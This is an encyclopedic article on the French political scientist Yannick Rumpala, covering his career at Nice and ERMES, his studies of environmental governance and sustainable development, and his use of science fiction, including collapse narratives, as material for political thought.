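# Yannick Rumpala: the career and work of a French political scientist

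## Training, university post and the order of his work

Yannick Rumpala is a French political scientist who teaches at Université Côte d'Azur in Nice and belongs to its research unit ERMES, the Équipe de recherche sur les mutations de l'Europe et de ses sociétés (research team on the changes in Europe and its societies). He first worked on environmental policy, particularly how public authorities deal with ecological problems, and later turned to sustainable development. Since 2010 he has also published on science fiction, which he treats as material for political thought. He has written about stories of ecological collapse, cyberpunk, which combines advanced technology with social breakdown, and the novels of Iain M. Banks, in which intelligent machines run most of the common affairs of a galactic civilisation.

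Much of Rumpala's environmental work concerns governance, in which public bodies steer collective affairs together with firms, associations and citizens. Political scientists use the term when, for example, a town council negotiates waste-reduction targets with supermarkets, residents' groups and the firm that runs the incinerator, and each takes on part of the job. A council that passes a by-law to cut waste is governing in the older sense.

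Rumpala's work on fiction draws on the thought experiment, an imagined "what if" situation that helps someone examine an idea that nobody can test in reality. In *Que faire face à l'apocalypse* ("What to do in the face of the apocalypse"), Rumpala (2016) compares science fiction's exploration of possible worlds to experiments of this kind. An article on his 2018 book in the architecture magazine *À vivre* lists the secession of the rich, a water shortage and the disappearance of crime as examples.

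### The doctorate

Rumpala took his doctorate in political science in 1999 at the Institut d'études politiques de Paris (Sciences Po). The title of his thesis begins *Questions écologiques, réponses économiques* ("Ecological questions, economic answers") and goes on to describe the work as an intersectoral analysis of how the public regulation of environmental problems changed around the turn of the 1980s and 1990s. These details come from the French national library's catalogue note, which Grafiati reproduces in its online bibliography *Dissertations / Theses on the topic 'Politique publique – Environnement'*. The note does not include the supervisor's name.

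"Intersectoral" means that he looked across several fields of policy rather than at just one, such as water or waste. The French word *régulation* is broader than the English "regulation" and covers taxes, incentives and agreements as well as rules.

Other doctoral students in France were working on related problems at the time, according to entries in Grafiati. Christine Cros, at Université Paris 1 in 1998, asked why governments seldom use instruments such as tradable pollution permits, which economists rate as efficient. She compared American policy on air pollution, which relied on permits, with French policy, which relied on regulation. In the same year Franck Aggeri, at the École des mines de Paris, studied car recycling as an example of authorities negotiating with industry, an approach between binding rules and economic instruments. Cros was concerned with economic efficiency and Aggeri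 with the management of innovation. Rumpala studied much the same policies in the same period, but as a political scientist he asked how public action itself was changing.

In 2003 L'Harmattan, in Paris, published a revised version of the thesis, about 370 pages long, as *Régulation publique et environnement*. The book uses the opening words of the thesis title as its subtitle.

### A maître de conférences in Nice

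The public record of the following years is thin. By about 2010 Rumpala was maître de conférences in political science at the Université de Nice and a member of ERMES, according to *Yannick RUMPALA*, his profile on nonfiction.fr, where he reviewed books. The profile is undated but mentions his 2010 book as recent. It does not say when he was appointed, and he may have held other posts in the roughly eleven years after his doctorate, so neither 1999 nor 2003 can be taken as the year he arrived in Nice.

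A maître de conférences holds a tenured French university post that combines teaching and research and ranks below professor. The French political science association (AFSP, 2025) reports that many maîtres de conférences are heavily overloaded with administrative work from the start of their careers, which hampers their research and delays their promotion.

Rumpala holds the *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (HDR), the French qualification above the doctorate that allows its holder to supervise doctoral students. *RUMPALA Yannick*, his author page at Futuribles, a Paris think tank on the future, describes him as "Lecturer (HDR)" at the University of Nice. Under a text of 23 November 1988, the HDR certifies a candidate's high scientific level, original approach, command of a research strategy in a sufficiently broad field, and capacity to supervise young researchers.

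According to AFSP, a candidate in political science normally submits three volumes: an original piece of research, an account of the candidate's path as a researcher, and a collection of the candidate's main publications. A senior colleague known as the *garant* writes in support of the file, a scientific committee at the university decides whether to accept the registration, and three rapporteurs must read the volumes before the defence. Expectations vary widely between doctoral schools. The longest original studies are about four times as long as the shortest, and the account of the candidate's path may be an activity report of some thirty pages or an autobiographical inquiry of more than a hundred.

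Neither profile gives the year of Rumpala's habilitation or the university where he defended it. The nonfiction.fr profile, from about 2010, does not mention it. This is only weak evidence that he obtained it later, because a three-sentence profile can easily omit a qualification.

Futuribles describes Rumpala as a lecturer with a habilitation (HDR), which allows its holder to direct theses officially. A lecturer with an HDR must still win a professor's post to reach that rank. French political scientists long became professors through the *agrégation*, a national competition, and regarded the habilitation as the slower route. The habilitation has become more important because fewer of them now want to sit the competition.

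### ERMES and the university's change of name

ERMES dates from 1992, according to RNSR's *Equipe de Recherche sur les Mutations de l'Europe et de ses Sociétés* (2023), the unit's entry in the French national register of research structures. It is on the Trotabas campus in Nice and belongs to a doctoral school for law, political science, economics and management. Until 2012 the register classed its work under three headings: institutions, governance and legal systems; the social world and its diversity (including sociology and anthropology); and the study of the human past.

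Université Côte d'Azur described ERMES more recently in a job advertisement, *Professeur·e des universités en Sociologie politique*, for a post that began in September 2024. It calls ERMES a multidisciplinary laboratory and divides its research into two axes, "Territoires" and "Représentations". The unit has also joined the Maison des Sciences de l'Homme et de la Société Sud-Est, a regional centre for the humanities and social sciences. Research on science fiction could fit under "Représentations", but the advertisement does not link Rumpala to either axis.

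He became director of ERMES on 6 July 2021, the day after Lucie Bargel's term ended, and still held the position when RNSR updated the sheet in July 2023. The university's 2024 advertisement lists him as the contact for questions about research. This is consistent with his being director, but the advertisement omits his title and does not prove that he still runs the unit.

Rumpala could lead a research unit as either a maître de conférences (lecturer) or a professor, so his directorship does not establish his rank. According to the AFSP, some French institutions let maîtres de conférences take on responsibilities similar to those of professors, without the higher salary, while others, notably faculties that jurists have historically dominated, keep the two groups strictly apart. The register and the advertisement both omit his rank, and only Futuribles, in an undated description, identifies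 him as a lecturer with the habilitation.

Rumpala's affiliation differs between publications because the state replaced his university with a new one. In the 2016 article he signs as a member of ERMES at Université Nice Sophia Antipolis, with an e-mail address at unice.fr. By 2023 the register listed him at the same research unit with an address at univ-cotedazur.fr. Decree no. 2019-785 of 25 July 2019 founded Université Côte d'Azur (French government, 2024). It appeared in the Official Journal the next day and took effect on 1 January 2020, according to Université Côte d'Azur, and it led to the dissolution of Université Nice Sophia Antipolis and of the grouping of local institutions alongside it.

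ERMES kept its name when it passed from the old university to the new one, so the different affiliations do not mean that Rumpala moved. Both nonfiction.fr and Futuribles use "University of Nice", the everyday name for the older institution. Université Côte d'Azur (2024) announced that another decree, in July 2024, had turned the experimental public establishment of 2020 into a *grand établissement*. This changed the university's legal status but not its name.

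### Journals

Rumpala sits on the scientific committee of *ReS Futurae*, according to Futuribles, which gives no joining date. *ReS Futurae* is a free online French-language journal of science fiction studies with double-blind peer review. The editors modelled it on *Science Fiction Studies*, an English-language journal founded in 1973, and the two journals exchange articles for translation. In *Aims and scope*, the editors say they want to build a community of French-language researchers on science fiction and to give a place to French-language works that English-speaking critics often neglect. Rumpala's seat on the committee gives him a role in a second field besides political science, one where most of the reference journals are in English.

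Rumpala has also written for *Futuribles*, a French journal of foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. The think tank behind it, Futuribles International, takes a long-term view of social change and stresses the room for manoeuvre that different actors have. His author page there does not give titles or dates for his contributions, so the list below omits them.

### The works in order

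The dates below for the thesis and the first book come from the national library's catalogue. The publishers and years of the later books come from nonfiction.fr and À vivre. The dates of the two earlier texts on fiction come from Rumpala's 2016 article, where he cites them.

- 1999: doctoral thesis, Institut d'études politiques de Paris, on changes in the public regulation of environmental problems.
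- 2003: *Régulation publique et environnement*, L'Harmattan, the reworked thesis.
- 2010: *Développement durable ou le gouvernement du changement total*, Le Bord de l'eau, on the transition to sustainable development as a way of governing change.
- 2010: a first article on science fiction, which he later cites on fiction as thought experiment.
- 2015: a further text on the same theme.
- 2016: *Que faire face à l'apocalypse ?*, in the journal *Questions de communication*, no. 30, on what readers can draw from stories of collapse.
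- 2018: *Hors des décombres du monde*, Champ Vallon, on ecology, science fiction and the ethics of the future.

Two short profiles of Rumpala emphasise different subjects, and on their own they might suggest that he had dropped one for the other. In about 2010, nonfiction.fr described him as a specialist in government and public regulation, chiefly in the field of the environment, and presented his book of that year as an extension of his 2003 book, without mentioning science fiction. The Futuribles profile mentions *ReS Futurae* but not environmental policy.

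Rumpala's work on sustainable development probably overlapped with his early work on science fiction. His book on the former and his first article on the latter both came out in 2010, and publication usually trails writing by months or years. He continued to write about ecology when he turned to fiction. The 2016 article starts from ecological problems and the way dystopian and post-apocalyptic stories dramatise them, and the subtitle of the 2018 book, *Écologie, science-fiction et éthique du futur*, lists ecology first. His material did change, however. The books of 2003 and 2010 deal with public policy, while in 2016 he was working from novels and films, which he found partly through online databases such as nooSFere and the Science Fiction and Fantasy Research Database at Texas A&M University.

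## Sustainable development as a way of governing change

Between his 1999 thesis and a 2011 article, Rumpala repeatedly examined how the work of government changes once public authorities take charge of ecological problems. He began with the place of economics in environmental policy. From 2008 onwards, he studied sustainable development, which officials usually define in the words of the United Nations commission's 1987 Brundtland report, as development that meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs.

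### Economic answers to ecological questions

In his thesis and 2003 book, Rumpala argues, as their titles indicate, that public authorities gave economic answers to ecological questions. His later references to the book explain some of the reasoning. In *Gouverner en pensant systématiquement aux conséquences ?* ("Governing by thinking systematically about consequences?"), Rumpala (2010) cites it on how ecological questions became public problems, meaning matters that authorities accept they must deal with. He cites it again when arguing that the damage done by development became harder to accept once it threatened to cost the community a great deal of money. He adds that economists' tools had gained ground in environmental policy before sustainable development gave them new uses.

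Massé (2005), in *Les instruments économiques des politiques d'environnement*, presents the economists' view that environmental resources are scarce and that people exploit them badly because they pay far less than the resources are worth to the community. Governments can respond with regulation, taxes or charges, markets in pollution permits, or ecological labels.

Suppose a state taxes a pollutant at €50 a tonne, and two factories each release 100 tonnes a year. The first factory can cut up to 60 tonnes at €20 a tonne, while any cut costs the second €80 a tonne. The first cuts 60 tonnes for €1,200 and pays €2,000 in tax on the remaining 40, a total of €3,200 instead of €5,000. The second cuts nothing and pays €5,000. A rule that made each factory cut 30 tonnes would reduce pollution by the same 60 tonnes, but the cuts would cost €3,000 instead of €1,200. The weakness of the tax is that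 the state fixes the price of pollution and not the quantity. If cutting actually cost the first factory €60 a tonne, neither factory would cut anything.

A political scientist would ask other questions about such a tax, such as who sets the €50 and whose estimate of the damage it is based on. In 2004, Rumpala published an article on how French officials call on and use economic expertise to manage environmental problems.

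### Does sustainable development call for more democracy?

By the early 2000s, official texts commonly presented sustainable development and democracy as going together. *Le développement durable appelle-t-il davantage de démocratie ?* (Rumpala, 2008) examines how officials came to link the two, mainly in France and the European Union.

The reasoning is that development can become sustainable only if every sphere of society changes, and the French government concluded in 2002 that the state could not manage this alone. The term "governance", which the United Nations and the World Bank had already spread, offered a way to talk about involving everyone else. Governance came to serve as a fourth, institutional pillar of sustainable development, beside the environmental, social and economic ones. Rumpala reports the idea of a fourth pillar without defending it. In 2001 the OECD, an organisation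 of mostly rich countries, studied the national strategies of Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom and drew up five criteria for success, including effective participation by those concerned. Principle 10 of the 1992 Rio Declaration also calls for citizens to take part in environmental decisions, and the Aarhus Convention of 1998 gave more precise recommendations. The European Commission even suggested that sustainable development could revitalise the democratic process.

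People repeated the link between sustainable development and democracy until it seemed self-evident to them. Rumpala finds it rather shaky and asks why either would lead to the other. More democracy might not lead to sustainable development if, for example, a majority prefers cheap fuel.

His doubts about the practice rest largely on the European consultations. When the Commission consulted the public on its sustainable development strategy for three months in 2004, it received a little over 300 replies to its long questionnaire and nearly 700 to the online one, from a Union of 25 member states. A 2006 hearing in Brussels had room for 200 people, so places effectively went to those who registered first. Those most likely to hear of such events are interest groups that can afford to monitor the institutions. Online questionnaires only let people react to proposals that officials have already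 drafted. Being heard does not guarantee influence either. In France, a 2005 report for the state planning commission criticized the state's lack of any obligation to answer the opinions of its consultative bodies, whereas Belgium required a reasoned reply within a set time.

Rumpala's more basic doubt concerns the purpose of participation. He thinks the official enthusiasm hides the problem of how to get people to change their behaviour without compelling them, which officials seldom state openly. Participation then becomes a "technology of government", a practical means of steering conduct, and democracy becomes a means as well as an end. The good citizen in these texts contributes actively to a project that somebody else has proposed and keeps any criticism constructive. Rumpala cites the political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos, who argues that public bodies negotiate with social groups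 out of functional need, not as part of a plan to democratise institutions.

Rumpala does not conclude that participation is a sham, and he also sees in these initiatives something of what the German sociologist Ulrich Beck calls reflexive democracy, in which the rules of politics are themselves a political matter. A town that lets residents monitor its commitments has changed a rule, even if the mayor did so to avoid lawsuits. Rumpala's evidence, though, consists mostly of documents by the bodies that organised the consultations, so it shows how they justified participation. To establish that they used it merely to win consent, he would have to trace particular contributions through to a decision, which he does not do.

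In *« Développement durable », « gouvernance » et « démocratie »*, Rumpala (2009) reworked the same analysis for *Politique et Sociétés*, the journal of Quebec's political science society. Much of the text is the same, but he puts more weight on how such a combination of ideas became established and what holds it together. He also points out that ideas pass back and forth between institutions and the social sciences. Scholars of governance have therefore helped supply some of the vocabulary they then find in official reports.

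### Governing by consequences

In the 2010 article on consequences, Rumpala treats sustainable development as an obligation towards the future. Governing used to consist mainly of taking action, but it increasingly involves thinking about what that action may cause, even long afterwards. He does not suggest that earlier governments ignored consequences, only that the demand to consider them systematically before every decision is new.

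For that to happen, people must first be able to see the consequences. Statistics, expert reports and images such as the "ecological footprint" turn suspicions into figures that people can share. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 report to the British government estimated that prompt action on climate change would cost around 1% of world output a year, against an eventual loss of 5% a year from doing nothing. Economists disputed his assumptions and methods, but anyone who ignored the dispute could draw the simple conclusion that acting costs less than not acting.

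Once a consequence is visible, attention returns to the stage where officials choose between options. This also changes what counts as a successful policy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf had argued that governments can earn legitimacy through results, by solving problems. Rumpala adds another kind of result, the capacity to avoid creating new ones.

The same demand applies to companies, officials and households, and it relies largely on self-restraint. France's 2005 national strategy aimed to enable everyone to measure the consequences of their daily actions and choices. Energy labels remind buyers of the electricity an appliance will use. A French law of 15 May 2001 requires listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they take account of the social and environmental consequences of their activity. European directives on packaging, old vehicles and electrical waste make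 producers responsible for their products after customers throw them away, in the hope that producers will design them differently.

Governing this way requires knowledge from evaluations before, during and after a policy, and from scenarios and models that link climate to the economy. Institutions then need indicators to detect problems as they form. Rumpala sees a drawback in this last requirement, because keeping development permanently sustainable takes constant monitoring, which moves preventive government towards surveillance of an endless flow of human activity.

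#### From Göteborg to the impact assessment

In European policy-making, for example, sustainable development went from a stated objective to an office procedure. In June 2001, the European Union's heads of government met in Göteborg and adopted the principle that their sustainable development strategy should have the Union examine the economic, social and environmental consequences of all its policies in a coordinated way and take them into account when making decisions.

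In its proposal for the meeting, the Commission had explained what this would involve. A careful study of a draft measure would cover its effects inside the Union and in other countries, and identify the groups that would bear the burden of change so that decision-makers could help them adapt. After Göteborg and another summit at Laeken that year, the Commission built a procedure for assessing major policies before adoption, and began using it in 2003. One stated purpose was to make compromises between competing objectives more explicit.

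Most of the Commission's assessments of major legislation relied on cost-benefit analysis, in which officials express the expected effects in money as far as possible and compare the totals. This turns a duty towards future generations into a calculation, and Rumpala observes that concern for consequences increasingly takes this form. The pattern resembles the one in his first book, where much of the answer to an ecological question was also economic.

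He names several limits. Officials cannot manage a consequence that nobody has foreseen, and uncertainty remains however good the models are. People also disagree about which consequences are bad. Some regard nuclear power as a remedy for climate change and others as a danger of its own, and no assessment procedure settles that dispute. Avoiding one harm may produce a worse one. He also wonders whether courts might one day hold a state liable for ignoring grave long-term consequences, as they had over asbestos.

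### Foucault and the governmentalisation of change

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "government" to mean the many ways of guiding people's conduct, not just law and force. Rumpala takes this approach mainly from Nikolas Rose, Peter Miller and Mitchell Dean, who later developed it. The bibliography of the 2008 article lists nothing by Foucault, and that of the 2010 article on consequences lists only *Surveiller et punir* (*Discipline and Punish*).

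From Rose and Miller, Rumpala takes the idea of a "rationality of government", a way of thinking that makes a problem governable. It includes a view of the authorities' duties, a conception of what they govern and how they can know it, and a language for discussing it. Sustainable development has all three: a duty to future generations, a planet that experts describe through models and indicators, and the vocabulary of sustainability. From Dean, he takes the "government of government", in which authorities turn their attention to their own procedures. Impact assessment fits this well, since the Commission uses it to discipline itself. Rumpala also draws on Foucault's study of prisons and discipline for what he calls "moral technologies", such as labels and company reports, though he takes the idea out of its repressive setting.

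These tools suit his material because they let him read a strategy paper or a questionnaire as part of the activity of governing. They are less useful for finding out whether a programme works, since someone can fully describe the rationality of a climate plan without measuring its effect on carbon dioxide emissions.

His 2010 book, *Développement durable ou le gouvernement du changement total*, applies the idea of government to change itself. The word "total" matches the ambition he had found in official texts for change to reach every sphere of society and every member of the population. A journal article from the same year, *Recherche de voies de passage au « développement durable » et réflexivité institutionnelle* (Rumpala, 2010), examines how institutions took up the idea of transition. They began to reflect on the transition, discuss it and treat it as something to govern.

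In *De l'objectif de « développement durable » à la gouvernementalisation du changement*, Rumpala (2011) calls this process the governmentalisation of change, meaning that institutions take up social change as something to organise and steer. He studies French and European initiatives to trace how authorities came to see change as a problem, how they wrote programmes for it in documents they called "strategies", and which procedures began to support those programmes.

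The French events that he recounts in the 2008 article illustrate this process. In November 2002, the government held a seminar on sustainable development, where it declared that the whole of society had to take part. In January 2003, it set up a national council, attached to the prime minister, to represent local authorities and civil society. A national strategy with action plans followed in June.

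### Changed aims, worsening indicators

Dominique Bourg's *Vers l'État durable et stratège* (2020) provides a hard test for this body of work, although it does not discuss Rumpala. Bourg, an honorary professor at the University of Lausanne who works on ecological thought, points out that all the global environmental indicators have kept worsening since sustainable development reached the international agenda. Greenhouse gas emissions have risen, many wild animal populations have collapsed, and pressure on resources has grown. He calls any successes relative at best. The old industrial countries curbed their direct energy use partly by moving carbon-heavy industry abroad and importing its products, so emissions on their own territory are generally only about half of their total.

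These trends are compatible with Rumpala's argument, which is that institutions changed their aims, their justifications and some of their methods. He often limits even this claim to what was visible "at least" in their discourse, and he does not claim that institutions put development on a sustainable path. In the conclusion to the article on consequences, he concedes that results were weak, as the European Union's 2009 progress report had acknowledged. He writes that institutions respond to weak results by restating their commitment, drawing on the political theorist Ingolfur Blühdorn, who describes a politics of simulation that sustains unsustainable conditions while professing to treat them. Rumpala considers calling the emerging form of government "attentional government", but thinks it more prudent to speak only of its premises, since its later development remains undefined and the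 interests involved do not fully converge.

Bourg's figures still give little reason to believe that anybody is steering society, as a title like "The government of total change" could suggest. They do not prove that the policies had no effect, since emissions might have risen faster without them. Finding out whether the new procedures reduced damage would require a different kind of evidence from the strategies, reports and consultation papers on which Rumpala mainly relies.

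The displaced emissions also show a gap between principle and practice. In 2001 the Commission had proposed that assessments include effects in other countries, which would cover those that make Europe's imports. But an official who learns of such an effect from an assessment remains free to accept it. Bourg instead wants a state that brings the use of energy and materials below scientifically set thresholds, with an ecological footprint of no more than one planet, and that obtains the people's consent through direct democracy.

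## Science fiction as material for political thought

In his work on sustainable development, Rumpala studied officials who try to foresee the consequences of a policy before they adopt it. Novelists and film-makers can invent the consequences and follow them over centuries. In 2010 he explained what political scientists might gain from this in *Ce que la science-fiction pourrait apporter à la pensée politique* ("What science fiction could bring to political thought"), an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*. In *Isabelle Lacroix et Karine Prémont (dir.), D'Asimov À Star Wars*, a review of a Quebec collection on the same subject, Ray (2017) counted Rumpala's article among the few that had opened up the question.

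### Changing one condition of social life

The method starts with an author changing one or more of the conditions under which people live together and working out what follows. Rumpala calls the result a "field of experience", in which authors can push questions about social change towards their logical consequences. Pahlisch and Turin (2023) quote this passage in *Enseigner la science-fiction dans ses perspectives politiques* and consider him perhaps the main French representative of the critics who use the genre to extend political thinking. According to *Les récits futuristes peuvent-ils aider à développer l’esprit critique ?* (2021), an account of a public discussion by the Paris science museum Cité des sciences, his examples there included a society that takes biotechnology as far as it will go, one that does the same with surveillance, and an economy even more capitalist than today's.

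Science fiction can lead readers to question things they take for granted, which Rumpala calls problematising. He takes the term from Foucault, for whom it means turning something into an object of thought, so that people can argue about what is true or false about it. For example, a novelist who imagines a society where the police hear every private conversation has to decide who listens, what people stop saying and whether neighbours still trust each other. A reader who had stopped noticing the cameras in her street may then begin to wonder who watches the footage.

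Whether a story comes true hardly matters for this purpose. Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) is set in Los Angeles in November 2019. A few months before that date, À vivre's reviewer pointed out that the real city had no flying cars and no forest of refinery chimneys. According to the reviewer, Rumpala regards the accuracy of such stories as a tiny part of their interest, because they give a definite form to real fears and possible solutions. A story that fails as a forecast can still be useful as a thought experiment if its consequences follow from its starting point.

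In *Littérature à potentiel heuristique pour temps incertains* ("Literature with heuristic potential, or potential to aid discovery, for uncertain times"), Rumpala (2015) also argued that people need to regain some hold on what is taking shape in a period of great and growing uncertainty, and that science fiction offers material they can adapt for this purpose. Descombes (2022) went further in *De l’avantage (ou non) de définir la science-fiction (comme expérience de pensée)* and proposed the thought experiment as a way to define the genre. Rumpala's argument requires only that readers can use many science fiction stories as thought experiments.

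Pahlisch and Turin agree that such stories can help people assess political ideas, but they find it hard to see how a hypothesis from a novel would become a decree or a law. Readers of fiction agree to pretend, whereas a political proposal wins support only if people believe in it without effort. They therefore think the political force of science fiction comes more from its aesthetic and narrative side than from any knowledge it provides. Drawing on the philosopher Jacques Rancière, they argue that someone absorbed in a novel temporarily steps outside her assigned social role, and that this is an experience of equality.

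Their point about laws barely weakens the 2010 article. In the passage that Ray quotes from it, Rumpala claims only that science fiction, approached as exploration, can encourage collective reflection. A novel could change what town councillors discuss even if they don't copy it. That effect would still need evidence, as would the equality that Pahlisch and Turin find in reading.

### Visions of collapse

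In his 2016 article on the apocalypse, Rumpala applied this approach to stories of collapse. These had become so common that they almost seemed to saturate people's ideas of the future, and he asked what could be productive about so much pessimism.

He worked with what he calls an open corpus, mostly novels in French and English, with some films. He searched nooSFere, the Texas A&M database, the French site Quarante-Deux and, for films, the Internet Movie Database. He favoured stories set in a more or less near future and left out alternate history. Scholars who had catalogued apocalyptic fiction also guided his choice.

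One can object, independently of his reviewers, that Rumpala chooses his works rather than sampling them. He gives no total and no rule that would let another researcher assemble the same list. One good example is enough when he uses a novel to clarify an idea, but the selection matters more when he makes claims about quantity, such as that the share of apocalyptic stories is growing or that most of them deal with the aftermath of the disaster. The choice of works can also determine what a researcher finds. Verpoorten (1992) searched science fiction for unusual political arrangements and reported that authors who invented freely in other areas showed very little interest in political innovation. Rumpala calls his corpus open, which partly answers the objection because it invites others to add works that do not fit.

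In the first of the article's three steps, Rumpala describes visions of collapse and how they reflect the fears of their time. In Richard Matheson's novel *I Am Legend* (1954), a mysterious epidemic of vampirism spares only the hero. In the 2007 film, the disaster begins with a virus that scientists had altered to fight cancer. The film *Snowpiercer* (2013) makes a similar change to the French comic it is based on. Both put the last humans on a train in an endless winter, but in the film an attempt to engineer the climate causes the winter. As computers became more powerful, films such as *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) cast artificial intelligence as the destroyer.

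Rumpala borrows a four-phase history of environmental disaster in science fiction from the American scholar Frederick Buell. Ecological problems entered the genre in the 1970s, in the wake of the environmental movement. In 1980s cyberpunk, a ruined environment was simply where people lived. Authors later made environmental ruin their central theme, and it finally reached mainstream cinema with films such as *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004).

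Walter M. Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* takes place after a nuclear war, the "Flame Deluge", has destroyed civilisation. Rumpala reads it as a novel about people's relationship to a science that they can use to destroy themselves. Its tone is pessimistic, because the survivors' descendants do not learn from the first war and recreate the conditions for another.

### What the stories may do to readers

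Rumpala then asks what purpose such bleak visions could serve. He distinguishes four possible functions according to how much a story makes people reflect and how much it makes them want to act.

| | Weak urge to act | Strong urge to act |
|---|---|---|
| Little reflection | Habituation: people get used to the idea of disaster | Warning: people see a danger in time to avoid it |
| Much reflection | Catharsis: people release their fears and feel reassured | Empowerment: people discover that they could take another path |

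Rumpala connects the warning function with the German philosopher Hans Jonas and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Jonas thought that fear could help people recognise what they must protect. Dupuy wants an image of the future repulsive enough to make people act and credible enough to be taken seriously. In the animated film *Wall-E* (2008), humans have left a planet buried under rubbish but still hope to return. Rumpala draws the moral that whatever people buy eventually becomes waste that somebody has to deal with.

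The same films can also calm an audience. Spectators enjoy the thrill in safety and may leave thinking that things are not so bad by comparison, which would help explain why disaster stories multiply without society changing course. Film studios sell catastrophe as entertainment, and Rumpala fears that people who see enough of it will get used to it and come to accept a future of severe constraint, or look to a strong state for protection.

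Rumpala's discussion of empowerment draws on Ulrich Beck, who suggested that the shock of a shared threat could have emancipating effects, and on Frédéric Claisse and Pierre Delvenne, who write about George Orwell's *1984*. The novel gave readers a way to talk about surveillance and to resist it. This came more from how people used the book as it circulated than from the text alone.

Rumpala does not assign *A Canticle for Leibowitz* to any of the four functions. Readers can easily take the novel as a warning that recovering lost knowledge will not prevent a second war, but they could also conclude that humans always repeat their mistakes and that nothing is worth trying. Rumpala deliberately leaves this nihilistic response out of his table, although he returns to discouragement when he discusses habituation.

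The table is more useful for distinguishing the possible effects than for establishing which of them occur. Rumpala calls the functions "possible" and bases them mainly on other theorists' work, without interviewing readers or audiences. The table also puts catharsis in the row for strong reflection, which is odd because it isn't clear that a spectator who goes home relieved that things are fine so far has reflected much.

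### Powers to act

The third step concerns the powers to act (*puissances d'agir*), the capacities that characters keep or regain to affect what happens to them. After a collapse, the institutions that protected them have vanished or barely function. Rumpala asks what individuals and groups can still do, how those abilities are now distributed and what resources people can count on.

Sometimes a disaster reverses the social order. In Philip K. Dick's *Dr Bloodmoney*, a young disabled man pushed aside before the nuclear war becomes valuable afterwards because he can repair things. In David Brin's *The Postman*, a wanderer puts on a postal worker's uniform and starts to deliver letters, partly to get food and shelter, but the mail links isolated towns and gives them some hope. Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* is much darker. Its survivors search for leftover supplies and can hardly tell whom to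 trust.

Rumpala looks in these stories for a shift from individual survival to collective effort, and from reacting to danger to planning ahead. In *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, an order of monks makes that shift by preserving what remains of scientific knowledge in books and handing it on for generations, which no lone survivor could do. The recovered knowledge restores people's power to act but does not make them wiser, and it leads to another war.

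Rumpala acknowledges that most of the powers in his examples are weak and that the characters struggle to combine them. A plot also needs characters who can act, as he half admits when he remarks that there would otherwise be little left to tell. The persistence of such powers in novels is therefore poor evidence of what real survivors could do. Rumpala does not present it as such, and compares these situations to what the philosopher Paul Ricœur called imaginary experiences of capacity, in which a reader tries out what people might do in circumstances that have not arisen.

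Rumpala raises a political doubt about the fresh start that stories of collapse seem to offer. He quotes the geographer Alain Musset, who sees in these stories an admission that people feel unable to change the world themselves, since nobody needs to organise a revolution if a disaster has already razed everything.

### Six lines of flight

In *Hors des décombres du monde* ("Out of the rubble of the world", 2018), Rumpala turned from the aftermath of collapse to ways of avoiding it or living differently. He calls these lines of flight (*lignes de fuite*), an expression from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought that we understand a society less by its contradictions than by the directions in which things escape from it. Rumpala had already used the term in the title of a June 2016 article listed in the Futuribles catalogue.

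À vivre's reviewer defines each of the six lines in a phrase but does not match them with works. The examples below illustrate these definitions and may not be the ones Rumpala uses.

- **Technological abstention:** people choose to keep to the techniques they strictly need. Sean McMullen's *Souls in the Great Machine*, which Rumpala discusses in 2016, has pedal-powered trains, although its characters use them for want of anything better.
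- **Self-managed frugality:** people adopt a libertarian and cooperative way of life. In Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, anarchists on a barren moon share work and goods without a state.
- **Arcadian secession:** a self-sufficient society withdraws and gives up growth. The reviewer mentions the forest cabin in the film *Oblivion* as a kind of regained paradise, though it houses a household and not a society.
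- **Automated abundance:** people solve their energy problems through technology, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.
- **Authoritarian conservationism:** someone imposes the protection of nature on humans, who tend to treat their own species as an exception. In the film *Silent Running* (1972), the last forests from Earth survive in domes on a spaceship, and a botanist kills to save one.
- **Natural spirituality:** all living beings share a felt connection, close to animism, the belief that animals, plants and places have spirits. The forest people of the film *Avatar* live in this way.

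Self-managed frugality and authoritarian conservationism both limit what humans take from nature, but they differ in who decides. On Le Guin's moon, the settlers can argue about the limits they live under. A central office proposes jobs, and anyone may refuse one. The settlers produce food, cloth and tools for their own use, and ration food during a drought. They give up private property and most comforts, and they also lose some independence, because their neighbours' disapproval partly takes the place of police. In *Silent Running*, the crew is ordered to destroy the forests, and the botanist Freeman Lowell decides alone to disobey. His dome exists to keep the plants alive and supplies nothing that people on Earth depend on. His decision leads to the deaths of his three colleagues and finally his own.

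Such comparisons clarify the drawbacks of each choice, but a plot can make a social order look workable without showing that it is. The reviewers do not raise this objection either. Le Guin's settlers turn up for unpleasant work, and Brin's towns trust a stranger in uniform, because the novelists wrote them that way. Rumpala's texts contain part of an answer. In 2016 he conceded that authors find it easy to depict total destruction and much harder to show how people would feed themselves or run an economy again, and he said that the prospects these stories open come without guarantees. In the discussion that Cité des sciences organised, he recommended that teachers have pupils check whether a lightsaber or a giant monster is physically possible, as the physicist Roland Lehoucq and the biologist Jean-Sébastien Steyer do. He did not propose a similar test for institutions. A researcher could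 devise one by comparing Le Guin's moon with real cooperatives and examining how those cooperatives fill the jobs nobody wants.

### Reviews of the book and the question of form

À vivre's reviewer found the book's main idea invigorating. The reviewer explains that Rumpala treats these stories as exercises in "applied political theory", partly because readers can see future generations living in the landscapes that people today will leave them. Apart from asteroids, most of the disasters are caused by humans, and the characters try to regain control of their future. Lethica, a research institute in Strasbourg that works on literature and ethics, also reviewed the book and indexed it under headings including Hans Jonas, scenario planning and the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson.

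The most critical assessment came from Langlet (2019), a specialist in the genre, who reviewed the book together with two by Jean-Paul Engélibert. Her review, *Science-fiction et fin du monde*, appeared in *ReS Futurae*, a journal whose scientific committee includes Rumpala. She credits both men with a positive contribution to the philosophy and politics of disaster, but calls their use of science fiction partial because they set aside either the framework of the genre or the works' existence as texts. She does not specify in her abstract which criticism applies to whom. The second probably applies to Rumpala, since he selects his works by genre and explains what distinguishes science fiction from other fiction.

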